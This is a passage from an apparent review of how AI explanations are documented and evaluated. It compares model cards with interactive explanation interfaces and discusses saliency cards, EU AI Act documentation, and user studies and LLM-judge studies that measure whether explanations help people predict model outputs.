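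Someone who relied on an explanation interface could easily miss this gap. The loan model has no input for age or sex, so its feature attributions would show only income and missed payments, however many refusals the officer looked at. A dashboard such as the What-If Tool can break errors down by group, but only if the dataset records age and sex and the user thinks to combine them.

A model card contains almost no information about individual cases. If Applicant A is a woman under 35, she learns from it that the model refuses 30% of the people in her group who would have repaid, but not why it refused her, whether the refusal was a mistake or what would have changed it. Mitchell and colleagues count people affected by a model among the card's readers, and hope that some will use it to seek a remedy. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a review of the format, mentions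 a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

Explanations are optional in the original model card proposal. It does include one interactive control, a slider for the decision threshold, which digital cards should ideally have so that readers can see how the error rates change, as they can in the What-If Tool.

A card's usefulness to readers also depends on which tests the developer ran. One example in the proposal is a card for a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version of the program performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. The card shows this because the developers tested the program on template sentences with different identity terms swapped in. Another test set might have missed the problem. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's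 accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and they doubt that standardisation can prevent misleading cards any time soon. According to Crisan and colleagues, cards are also laborious to write, and writers often leave out the results by group.

### Cards and interfaces side by side

| | Model card | Explanation interface |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Fixed until someone issues a new version | Changes with the case, the settings and the user's question |
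| Comparing models | Easy if the cards use the same measures and test data | Hard unless both models run in the same tool on the same cases |
| Who chooses the questions | The writer, guided by the headings | The user, within the limits set by the designer |
| Cost | Testing the model and writing a page or two | Software and usually a running model; custom-built articles cost a great deal more |
| Upkeep | A new version for each release of the model | The model, data, explanation method, text and software must all stay in step |
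| Can an auditor cite a stable version? | Yes, by date and version number | Only with a saved record of the model version, inputs and settings |
| What it can reveal about a single case | Error rates for the groups that the person belongs to | The output, an explanation of it and the effect of changing an input |

The best reason to keep a fixed form is probably that it makes models easier to compare. If two lenders measure the share of good borrowers refused on the same test data, a buyer can compare their models quickly. Comparing them through two interactive dashboards is much harder, because any difference may come from the cases the buyer happened to try. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This suggests that some people use cards to choose models, though download counts don't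 show whether they understood what they were choosing.

Readers can miss important results with either format. If the bank leaves age out of its model card, perhaps because the results are embarrassing, readers can't recover those results from the card. A dashboard with the right data would let a user work out the results by age herself, but she might never think to look. A sensible designer could put the bank's standard results on the opening screen, so that every user sees at least those before choosing her own questions.

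### Documents about the explanation methods

A model card may not describe how an explanation tool works, and the tool's own screen may not either. The officer who sees a bar chart for Applicant B needs to know whether it came from LIME, which ranks missed payments first, or from SHAP, which ranks income first. Some researchers have therefore proposed standard documents for explanation methods.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) provides a template for describing explanation methods, with 36 items under five headings. The functional items cover which models and data a method works with. The operational items cover how people interact with it and what they need to know beforehand. Usability includes how truthful an explanation is and how far it holds beyond the case at hand, safety includes privacy and stability, and validation covers tests with people or artificial data.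 Only one of the 36 items covers whether an explanation is static or interactive. A static method might always show the strongest factors for and against a prediction, which doesn't help a user who wants to know about another factor.

The safety items matter more for an interactive tool than for a printed explanation, because a user can query it many times. Suppose the bank's dashboard displays scores, and a visitor knows that the model is a weighted sum of two inputs plus a constant. She tries an applicant with no income and no missed payments, then one with an income of 1 and no missed payments, then one with no income and one missed payment. The scores are 0, 2 and −3, from which she can work out the whole formula. An auditor may want this, but a bank that regards its model as a trade secret would object. Sokol and Flach suggest, among other remedies, giving the general direction of a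 change instead of exact values.

Sokol and Flach also point out that a method can lose good properties when it is implemented in software. Counterfactual explanations, for example, could in principle let users ask for the particular change they care about, but many programs don't offer this. A fact sheet should therefore state whether each entry describes the method in theory or an actual implementation. Sokol and Flach argue that such a sheet might have prevented some of the problems that later studies found in LIME, including unstable explanations. This is speculation, and filling in a sheet takes a lot of work, as they admit. They propose that people share the work in an online repository that keeps old versions. They still think the researchers and engineers who build a method are the best people to write its sheet, though those people also have the most reason to overstate its strengths.

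In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) proposed a shorter document for feature attribution methods, which they call saliency methods. They reviewed 33 evaluations and 25 papers that introduced methods, then chose ten attributes to document. Five describe how the method works, such as how long it takes to run and whether it gives the same result each time. Three describe whether its output changes when the input, the model or the label under examination changes. The other two describe what people see, namely how many unimportant inputs the method highlights and whether the picture misleads them about which inputs matter.

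In one of their examples, a saliency card could prevent a serious mistake. A method called integrated gradients compares an image with a baseline, just as the loan attributions compared Applicant A with an average or blank applicant. The usual baseline is all zeroes, a black image. Any black pixel in the real image is then identical to the baseline and receives no importance, even if the model relied on it. In an X-ray, black pixels can indicate a fracture, so the explanation would mark the fracture as unimportant. A hospital that read the saliency card would know to choose another baseline or another method.

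Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out whether the cards are useful. One was a radiologist who had never used such methods, and the other eight had mostly chosen theirs for their popularity. With the cards, people decided which attributes mattered for their work and picked a suitable method within minutes. Their priorities conflicted. A computational biologist wanted as few highlighted inputs as possible, because colleagues had to interpret very long molecular sequences, while a developer of saliency methods wanted to see every relevant input, in case the model relied on something it shouldn't. MIT EECS's *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, a news article from the researchers' university, adds that the radiologist preferred some noise in the images. These interviews support describing methods in detail instead of giving each a single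 grade, but the researchers didn't test whether people judged a model better with the method they picked.

Sokol and Flach think every method should be stable, while Boggust and colleagues treat stability as a matter of choice. Boggust's team reports that LIME and SHAP can give significantly different results when rerun on the same case. The radiologist disliked this variation, but one researcher thought it might be useful because it could reveal several reasons for the same output. The variation is a problem for an auditor, who can't cite an explanation as evidence if the next person to run the tool gets a different one, unless the tool saves the result or fixes its random seed.

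### What EU law requires in writing

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chat assistants, to produce written documents. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, lists four main duties. Providers must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the law classes the model as a systemic risk.

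Article 53 doesn't require explanations of individual outputs or anything interactive. It also doesn't cover the bank's loan model, which isn't a general-purpose model. The Act deals with high-risk systems in a separate chapter.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that companies can use for the first two duties. Following the code is optional, and companies may show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Like a model card, the form has fixed headings and short entries, with recommended lengths of about 20 words for the model's architecture, 200 for its intended uses and 400 for the training process. Unlike a model card, it need not be public, because the code only encourages companies to consider publishing the information. The form also specifies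 who receives each item. For example, only the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, gets the exact number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), while business customers and national authorities get a range.

Under the code, each form carries a date and a version number, and companies that sign up must update it when the facts change. They must also protect it from unintended alterations and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. An auditor in 2030 could therefore check what a company had written in 2026. To allow the same check on an explanation interface, someone would have to archive the model, data and software together and keep them all working.

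### A model card with interactive controls

Crisan and colleagues tried to combine the two formats in an interactive model card. It keeps a card's usual contents and adds ways to query the model and its data. They designed it for analysts who work with machine learning but have no formal training in it. The sentiment-analysis model in their study labels a sentence as positive or negative.

They began by interviewing ten experts in fields such as machine learning, language processing and ethics. The experts looked at slides with mocked-up interactions, which showed a standard card, a report on the model's performance in different subsets of the data, and an interactive card. All ten doubted that an analyst without training would understand the cards or know how to act on them. Six objected to the technical language, and all ten found that the standard card had too much text to skim, problems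 unrelated to a lack of controls. Eight thought the layout of the interactive card helped, although one of the ten called it cluttered and overloaded.

The researchers then built a working version. One side has an overview in plainer words, with a short bulleted summary and technical details that stay hidden until the user opens them. The other side has a chart of the model's performance, both overall and for sentences that mention particular groups, such as those defined by race or gender. The user can define more groups, upload a dataset or type a sentence to see how the model labels it. A warning appears when a group is too small for its results to be reliable. One expert using the prototype had been impressed by the model's performance on a group before noticing how few sentences the result was based on.

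One of the experts, a senior researcher in language processing, insisted that standardisation is critical to model cards and should stay. This expert argued that interactivity adds subjectivity, and that the subjective parts should look different from the rest. The worry is reasonable, because when a user of the working card types a sentence and disagrees with the model's label, the software treats the user's answer as correct and updates the performance chart. Suppose two analysts type the same ten sentences. If one disagrees with the model three times and the other never does, their charts will show accuracies of 70% and 100%. This is harmless while each analyst is exploring, but a manager who received screenshots of both charts could easily mistake them for test results.

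For the second study, Crisan and colleagues recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning or language-processing models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Even so, the paper lists 11 as advanced or expert in machine learning or data science, and one had the job title "Machine Learning Researcher". In an hour-long interview, each analyst first explored the standard card while thinking aloud. The researchers then demonstrated the interactive card, let the analyst explore it and asked the analyst to compare the two.

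Almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did from the standard card alone. The mistakes listed in the paper add up to eight people. Four thought the model sorted text into categories but didn't know which, one mistook the training dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. The other two correctly said that the model did sentiment analysis, but wrongly thought that the more general model it was built from did too. Their answers could be counted as correct, but six failures would still be a poor result for a document whose main purpose is to tell people what a model is for.

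With the interactive card, 18 of the 20 found the information easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use such a card in their daily work. These figures measure perceived understanding. Crisan and colleagues also conclude that the interactive card helped people understand correctly what the model did, but they don't give a count to compare with the eight mistakes. The study also didn't test whether anyone could predict the model's label for a new sentence.

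The comparison also favoured the interactive card in several ways. Everyone saw the standard card first, so they had already spent part of the hour on the same model when they reached the interactive one. The researchers also demonstrated the interactive card, and its text was new. With the standard card, people had to piece together information from two documents, one for the sentiment model and one for its predecessor. The interactive card summarised the task in a side panel and highlighted the key words, so anyone who had been unsure what the model did could read it there.

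The standard card was already slightly interactive, because it had a box where users could type a sentence and see the model's label. One analyst praised the new card for making it easy to try out sentences, and thought this had previously required running the model in Python. The analyst may have overlooked the box on the standard card, in which case making it more visible might have fixed the problem.

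Crisan and colleagues credit many features of the new card besides interaction. When analysts described what had helped them, 16 mentioned visual and interactive elements, 15 the ability to add examples, 13 the layout and 6 the language. Participants preferred the new card to the standard one even without its interactive parts, and the researchers note that many of its useful features, such as warnings and visual cues, would work on an ordinary card. They conclude that the benefits of interaction came mainly through careful design of the information. The study is therefore good evidence that this standard card was badly written for its readers, but weaker evidence that controls help people understand a model. To separate the effect of the controls from that of the writing and layout, the researchers would have needed a third card with the new text and layout but no controls.

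Four analysts said the new card's text, visuals and options were too much together, and five found parts of the screen confusing. The card also did little to make people think about ethics or unintended uses, which are among the main reasons for having model cards. The designers had supplied template sentences on sensitive subjects, but most analysts preferred to type their own, and only four said these features could prompt a discussion. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another had taken "bias" to mean a statistical problem unrelated to discrimination. Two analysts opposed adding more guidance on ethics and safety because they feared it would give people a false sense of security.

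## Tests in which users predict the model's output

A simulatability test measures how often people correctly predict a model's output, and compares their scores with and without explanations. Crisan and colleagues' study of model cards did not include one. The studies in this section all used screens made for the experiment, so they tested ways of explaining a model rather than finished products.

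### The steps of the test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a version with four steps. For the loan model, it would go like this:

1. The loan officer studies 16 past applications. For each, she sees the true answer and the model's output, but no explanation.
2. She puts them away and predicts the model's output for 32 new applications.
3. She returns to the same 16 past applications, this time with explanations.
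4. She puts them away again and makes a second prediction for each of the 32 new applications.

The measure of interest is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If she gets 20 of the 32 right in step 2 and 24 right in step 4, her accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

In *forward simulation*, the user predicts the model's output for a new case. In *counterfactual simulation*, she sees a case with the model's output and predicts what the output will be after someone alters the case. For example, she might see that the model refused Applicant A, who has an income of 4 and two missed payments, and predict the output for an income of 4.5. (The score rises from 2 to 3, so the output is still a refusal.) She answers once without an explanation of the original refusal and once with one.

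In the forward test, users have to remember what they learned from the examples and apply it to a new case, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants found difficult. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stays on the screen, but it describes the original case, so users have to work out whether it still holds for the changed one.

### How to score well without understanding the model

If the loan model approves 80% of the applicants in the test, someone who always answers "approve" scores 80% without knowing anything about the model. Such a test can also hide real learning. Suppose there are 50 applicants, of whom the model approves 40 and refuses 10. Before the explanations, the officer always answers "approve" and gets 40 right. Afterwards she recognises 6 of the 10 refusals but wrongly expects a refusal for 8 of the 40 approvals. She now gets 32 + 6 = 38 right, so her accuracy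 falls from 80% to 76% although she knows more about the model. In a test with equal numbers of approvals and refusals, her accuracy would rise from 50% to 70% with the same error rates.

People can also score well because they know the subject. If the model is right about 90% of applicants, an experienced lender who ignores it and judges who will repay could score as much as 90%. Hase and Bansal blocked both shortcuts by testing people on equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives (for the loan model, correct and incorrect approvals and refusals). A person who always knew the true answer would then match the model only half the time. In their counterfactual test, each alteration had an even chance of leaving the output unchanged, so repeating the original output didn't help either.

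Another problem is that the explanation can give away the output. Hase and Bansal's LIME display, for example, included the output that LIME's weighted sum predicts. If the officer can see that display while she predicts the output for the same applicant, she can read off the answer. Her accuracy might rise from 60% to 100% even if she has no idea what the model will do with the next applicant. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for the explanations and for the test. In their own forward test, they used different cases for each.

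Hase and Bansal's design also has a weakness, because everyone took the test first without explanations and then with them. By the second round, participants had studied the examples twice and had already seen the test cases. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise this fixed order and use separate groups, giving explanations to some participants and not to others. This removes the effect of practice, but researchers need more participants to detect the same gain because people differ in ability.

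### Models with visible weights

Explanations should be most likely to help when a model is simple enough for an interface to show all of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw apartments on the Upper West Side of New York and a model that, like the loan model, used a weighted sum to predict their prices.

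The researchers independently varied whether the model used two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers also matched the two models so that their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, agreed for almost every apartment in the test. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the model's presentation on screen.

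The first experiment had 1,250 participants, a fifth of whom had no model. The others practised on ten apartments. Then, for each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the actual price. The researchers measured error as the absolute difference between the guess and the model's prediction. People who saw two weights had the smallest errors, and people who saw eight had larger errors than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

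It is unclear how much the participants who saw two weights understood, because the weights stayed on the screen while they guessed the model's prediction. They could multiply the bathrooms by $350,000 and the square feet by $1,000. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that this is simple multiplication and that the result can't be generalised to more complex models. But a pilot for the third experiment, in which participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, suggests that people also learned something. Those who had seen two weights with earlier apartments came closer to the prediction than the other groups did, perhaps because they had started to use the weights themselves.

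The experiments also tested whether people would notice a large error. The first two ended with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. Being able to predict the model did not help them correct it here (a later section covers experiments on fault-finding).

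In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. This time, visible weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the error. The fourth experiment had 800 people and used only the two-input model. Some participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again did worse if they could see the weights, but with it the difference was no longer significant.

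Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suggests that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. They also think people's guesses about the model's prediction may have influenced their own price estimates in the first two experiments. People who weren't shown the model's weights wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. That low guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price, and may have pulled their estimate towards a more sensible figure. The guesses can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and visible weights still did harm. The evidence for distraction is also incomplete, because the warning both pointed out the layout and asked people to take it into account in their predictions, which comes close to telling them to adjust the price.

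The researchers propose three ways designers could still use these results. An interface could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate first, or hide the weights until users request them. The researchers tested hiding the weights only by leaving them out altogether.

### Explanations of neural networks

Nobody can work out a neural network's output from a short list of weights, so the explanation has to leave things out. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two networks. One network labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and the other predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice, the second time with a different dataset and method. Together they made 2,166 predictions of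 the networks' outputs.

Besides LIME, the methods were:

- *Anchor*, which finds a rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies
- *Decision Boundary*, which changes the case step by step until the output flips
- *Prototype*, which shows the most similar of a set of typical cases
- *Composite*, which combines the other four

Prototype is itself a neural network, so people who used it alone were predicting that network's output, not the output of the network the other methods explain. The table gives each method's gain in percentage points. The two left columns and the two right columns divide the same answers in different ways.

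| | Film reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant, and both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 20 points for LIME on census data and about 1 to 18 points for Prototype in the counterfactual test. The table contains 20 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result even if none of the methods worked. Most of the other intervals are wide enough to include useful gains as well as losses, so the study doesn't show that the other methods fail. Hase and Bansal ask readers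 to treat the results with caution.

One of their counterfactual questions shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for predicting the model's output. The original review called a film "bittersweet", and the network labelled it positive. The altered version replaced several words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", and the network labelled it negative. Anchor's explanation of the original output was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that reviews with this word were likely to be labelled positive. The altered review didn't contain the word, so the rule didn't apply and gave users no information about the new output. LIME gave small weights to five words, three of which the altered version replaced, but the weights didn't suggest that the output would change. Only 7 of the 13 answers given with explanations were correct.

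Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Composite was among the highest rated in both domains, though it raised accuracy on the census data by only a third of a point. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants were right more often when they had rated the explanation highly.

#### Pictures with highlighted parts

For image models, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that counted for or against an output. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested such maps with 64 people, using a model that looked for objects in photographs. For each of 14 test photographs, participants saw 12 similar ones with the model's results: six in which it had correctly found a cat or horse, three in which it had missed one, and three in which it had reported one that wasn't there. They then predicted whether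 the model would find the animal in the test photograph, and received £8 plus 50 pence for each correct answer. Half the participants saw saliency maps on the 12 examples. Nobody saw one on the test photograph, because it could have given away the answer.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the two groups is just significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14.

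The maps did help people name some of the image features to which the model is sensitive, but knowing these features is of limited use for predicting its output. In another example from the paper, a map highlights the rails below a train, which suggests that the model uses rails to recognise trains. A user who knows this still can't tell whether the model will recognise a train when the rails are half hidden, or mistake a fence for rails. She would also need to know how much weight the model gives the rails and what else could outweigh them.

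Colin and colleagues tested six methods for making such maps in a larger study of 1,150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants learned from examples with or without maps, then predicted the model's output for new images without a map. The researchers also gave one group a map of the image's visually striking parts, which contains no information about the model. If that group had improved as well, the benefit might have come from any sort of highlighting.

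They measure the benefit as a ratio instead of a difference:

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The ratio and the difference can rank results differently. An improvement from 50% to 60% and one from 80% to 96% both have a utility of 1.2, but the gains are 10 and 16 points. The published scores combine three rounds of testing:

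| Task | Uninformative map | Six saliency methods |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Two kinds of leaf | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Everyday images, half of them misclassified | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The maps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the model had learned to go by the background (snow or grass) rather than the animal. After the last round of examples, people who had seen maps from a method called GradCAM predicted the model's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. In this task, a map that highlights the background shows the user nearly the whole rule the model follows. None of the methods helped with everyday images from ImageNet, a large image collection, and GradCAM had the lowest score of the six.

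A test on huskies and wolves is therefore little help in choosing a method for an interface if the real task is more like the everyday images. Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted whether a method would help people. Failures were easier to predict from how complex the map looked and how hard it was to tell which feature of the highlighted area mattered.

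### Ranges of values and puzzling words

These studies are now five years old or more. A newer idea is to replace the single counterfactual with a range. An interface could show Applicant A that the model approves anyone with an income between 5 and 8 and no more than two missed payments, instead of showing her that an income of 5 would have got her the loan. The range covers many more cases, so it ought to give the user a better idea of where approvals begin.

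Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared ranges, single counterfactuals, importance scores for each input, and no explanation among 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. In the first part, participants saw the facts about a house, the model's predicted price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation. The difference was not significant for single counterfactuals (p = 0.079) or importance scores (p = 0.163).

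The paper counts this as better understanding of the model, but participants were estimating the true price with the model's prediction in front of them. They may have done better just by moving their estimates closer to the prediction. This is plausible because, in a later part of the study, the group with ranges chose to leave the estimate to the model more often than the group without explanations. The second part of the study tested simulatability directly. Participants saw only the facts about a house and had to predict the model's output, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. The ranges may therefore have improved people's price estimates, but there is no evidence that they improved measured understanding.

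Ranges and single counterfactuals did not differ significantly from each other, although the paper also claims that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. One of the two was significantly better than no explanation and the other narrowly missed significance, but their estimated effects (−0.164 and −0.123) are close. A larger study might well find that both help, or that neither does.

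An explanation can also be faithful and easy to read but seem wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied models that label Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The word "problems" counts towards a positive label, presumably because satisfied buyers write that they had none. In reviews of car parts, "fit" counts towards a negative label, because people tend to mention the fit only when it is bad. A user who sees "fit" highlighted as a reason for a negative label could easily think the model has made a mistake, or might invent a reason why the word matters. Qu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted words at random, and people still came up with reasons why those words mattered.

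Qu's team tested several remedies with 300 people, split among six versions of the screen. One tool was a pie chart showing how many positive and negative reviews in the training data contain a given word. Others showed whole reviews, or common phrases such as "5 minutes to install" in positive reviews and "broke within minutes" in negative ones. With the pie chart alone, people correctly judged which label a word indicated, but they didn't find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Combining the chart with reviews or phrases gave the best results.

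Correct answers with the pie chart are weak evidence of understanding, because participants could almost read the answer off the chart. The reviews and phrases are more interesting, since they helped participants explain why a word indicated a particular label. But participants judged only single words. The study didn't test whether they could predict the label of a whole review, in which "fit" might appear beside "great" and "returned".

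### When a language model explains itself

A chat assistant's explanations of its own answers may be plausible without being faithful, but they could still help people predict its output. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and explanations by GPT-4, now an old model. Participants saw a yes/no question, a "robot's" answer to it and a related question, and predicted the robot's answer to the related question. They then predicted again, this time with the robot's explanation of its original answer.

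Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700. The clearer effect was on average confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study was small and everyone had already practiced in a first round, so the two-point gain in accuracy is weak support for Hong and Roth's conclusion that the explanations help people predict the model.

The gain from explanations depended on how the researchers made the related questions, and ranged from −2 to +6 points across seven methods. When they replaced a word such as "all" with "some", there was little room to improve, because people were right 82% of the time even without an explanation, often by assuming that the robot would give the same answer again. When the related question overturned an assumption in the original one, people were right 36% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than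 guessing, and 40% of the time with one.

Participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the related question. One of the robot's explanations mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to work out how the robot would answer whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the robot's answer.

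### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model as the participant. This "simulated user" or "judge" receives the examples and explanations, predicts the output of the model under study, and is scored like a human participant. It can answer thousands of questions in the time 28 volunteers need for a few hundred, but its scores are useful only if explanations affect its predictions much as they affect people's.

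Hong and Roth also ran their test with two such judges. The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges' averages also cover explanations by models other than GPT-4. On the questions people had answered, the judge gave the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Random guesses between the two possible answers would agree half the time. The paper also reports how often the judges guessed, which suggests that they could decline to answer, while the human participants had to choose. If a declined question counts as wrong, part of the judges' gain may come from guessing more often.

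In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used only a language model as the predictor, to compare different kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions. Each pair asked about the same passage of text. The judge saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other. These are the gains across three models, in percentage points:

| Explanation of the original answer | Gain |
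|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Influential sentence and words together | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rewording the evidence to make it more fluent did little to help the judge. Step-by-step reasoning produced a large gain, but that gain is harder to interpret. When the judge read the reasoning of a model called Llama and then predicted Llama's own answers, it gained 24.0 points. When it read the same reasoning and predicted other models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, so roughly three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. The reasoning helped the judge understand the passage, and that understanding is enough to predict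 the answers of any model that reads the passage competently.

For example, one question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would give a date. After reading in the explanation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The judge had learned about the passage, but may not have learned anything about how the model works.

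A language model that stands in for a user may not need an explanation to predict another model's output. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended earlier tests in which language models predicted the labels that other models gave to texts. They tried three families of explanation: feature attributions, written reasons, and "concepts", meaning groups of words that describe a pattern inside the model. Explanations brought only small gains for three of the four language models used as simulated users, and the pattern was reversed for the fourth.

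To find out why, they also ran the test with nothing but a description of the task and the names of the possible labels. The simulated user got no explanations and not a single example of the model's behaviour, and yet it matched the model more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Half the test cases were ones that the model had got wrong. A simulated user that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%, and a score of 70% requires

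0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e = 0.7, so e = 0.4

where e is the share of the model's errors that the simulated user reproduces. So even one that got every other case right would have to make the same mistakes as the model in at least 40% of the cases where the model was wrong. It could do this without knowing anything about the model if both found the same texts misleading.

Poor explanations could also score as well as good ones. In one test, the model sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Across the tests that used concepts, both methods averaged 0.712. A person would presumably find the first description more helpful, but the simulated user could already recognize a dentist's biography.

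Poché and colleagues infer that the simulated users mostly solve the original task themselves and give their own answer as the prediction. This doesn't prove the explanations went unused, as the researchers note. Explanations helped more on a dataset with easily confused labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulated users could rely less on their own answers. Telling the simulated users to imitate the model didn't fix the problem and generally lowered their scores.

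The earlier tests tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class_0", so that the simulated user had to work out what each one meant from the examples and explanations. Poché's team showed that this lets explanations give away the answer again. They invented a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class. With ordinary labels, it amounts to "the model predicted 'surgeon' because of the concept 'surgeon'", but with neutral labels the simulated user can learn from it that Class_0 means surgeon. In that case it beat every real explanation method in the comparison.

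They recommend including this empty explanation as a check whenever the labels are hidden, testing on more of the model's errors, and using several language models as simulated users. The check takes little effort, and if a method can't beat an explanation with no content, there is no evidence from the test that it helps anyone understand the model. But a method that passes may still fail with people, who read differently from language models and gained far less in Hong and Roth's test.

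## Experiments that compare interactive with fixed explanations

Interactive explanations often contain more information than fixed ones and take longer to use, and either difference could help people understand a model. To find out what interaction itself adds, an experimenter has to give two groups the same information and let only one group choose what to look at.

### Why the information has to match

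Suppose one group of loan officers sees the attribution for Applicant A, in which income contributes −2 and missed payments −3. A second group sees the same two bars and also gets a slider for each input. The officers with sliders then do better on a test of the loan model. Perhaps moving the sliders made them think harder. But the sliders also gave them outputs for other incomes, which the first group never saw. The first group might have done just as well with a printed table:

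| | Income 3 | Income 4 | Income 5 | Income 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| One missed payment | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| Two missed payments | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |
| Three missed payments | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

A fairer experiment would compare the sliders with this table, although readers of the table would still see 16 outputs at once, while slider users would see only the ones they try. A stricter experiment would have one officer use the sliders and another watch a recording of everything she tried. Both would see the same cases in the same order for the same length of time, but only the first would choose them.

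The table is possible only because the loan model has two inputs. With six inputs and ten values for each, it would need a million cells. In practice, much of the appeal of controls is that they give people access to information that wouldn't fit on a page. An experiment with unequal information can therefore still tell a bank which of two tools works better, but not whether the controls or the extra content made the difference. (The study of interactive model cards had this problem too.)

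Only two of the experiments below come close to giving both groups the same information. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) compared two ways of searching the same data. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat assistant with written answers on the same topics.

### What-if interfaces

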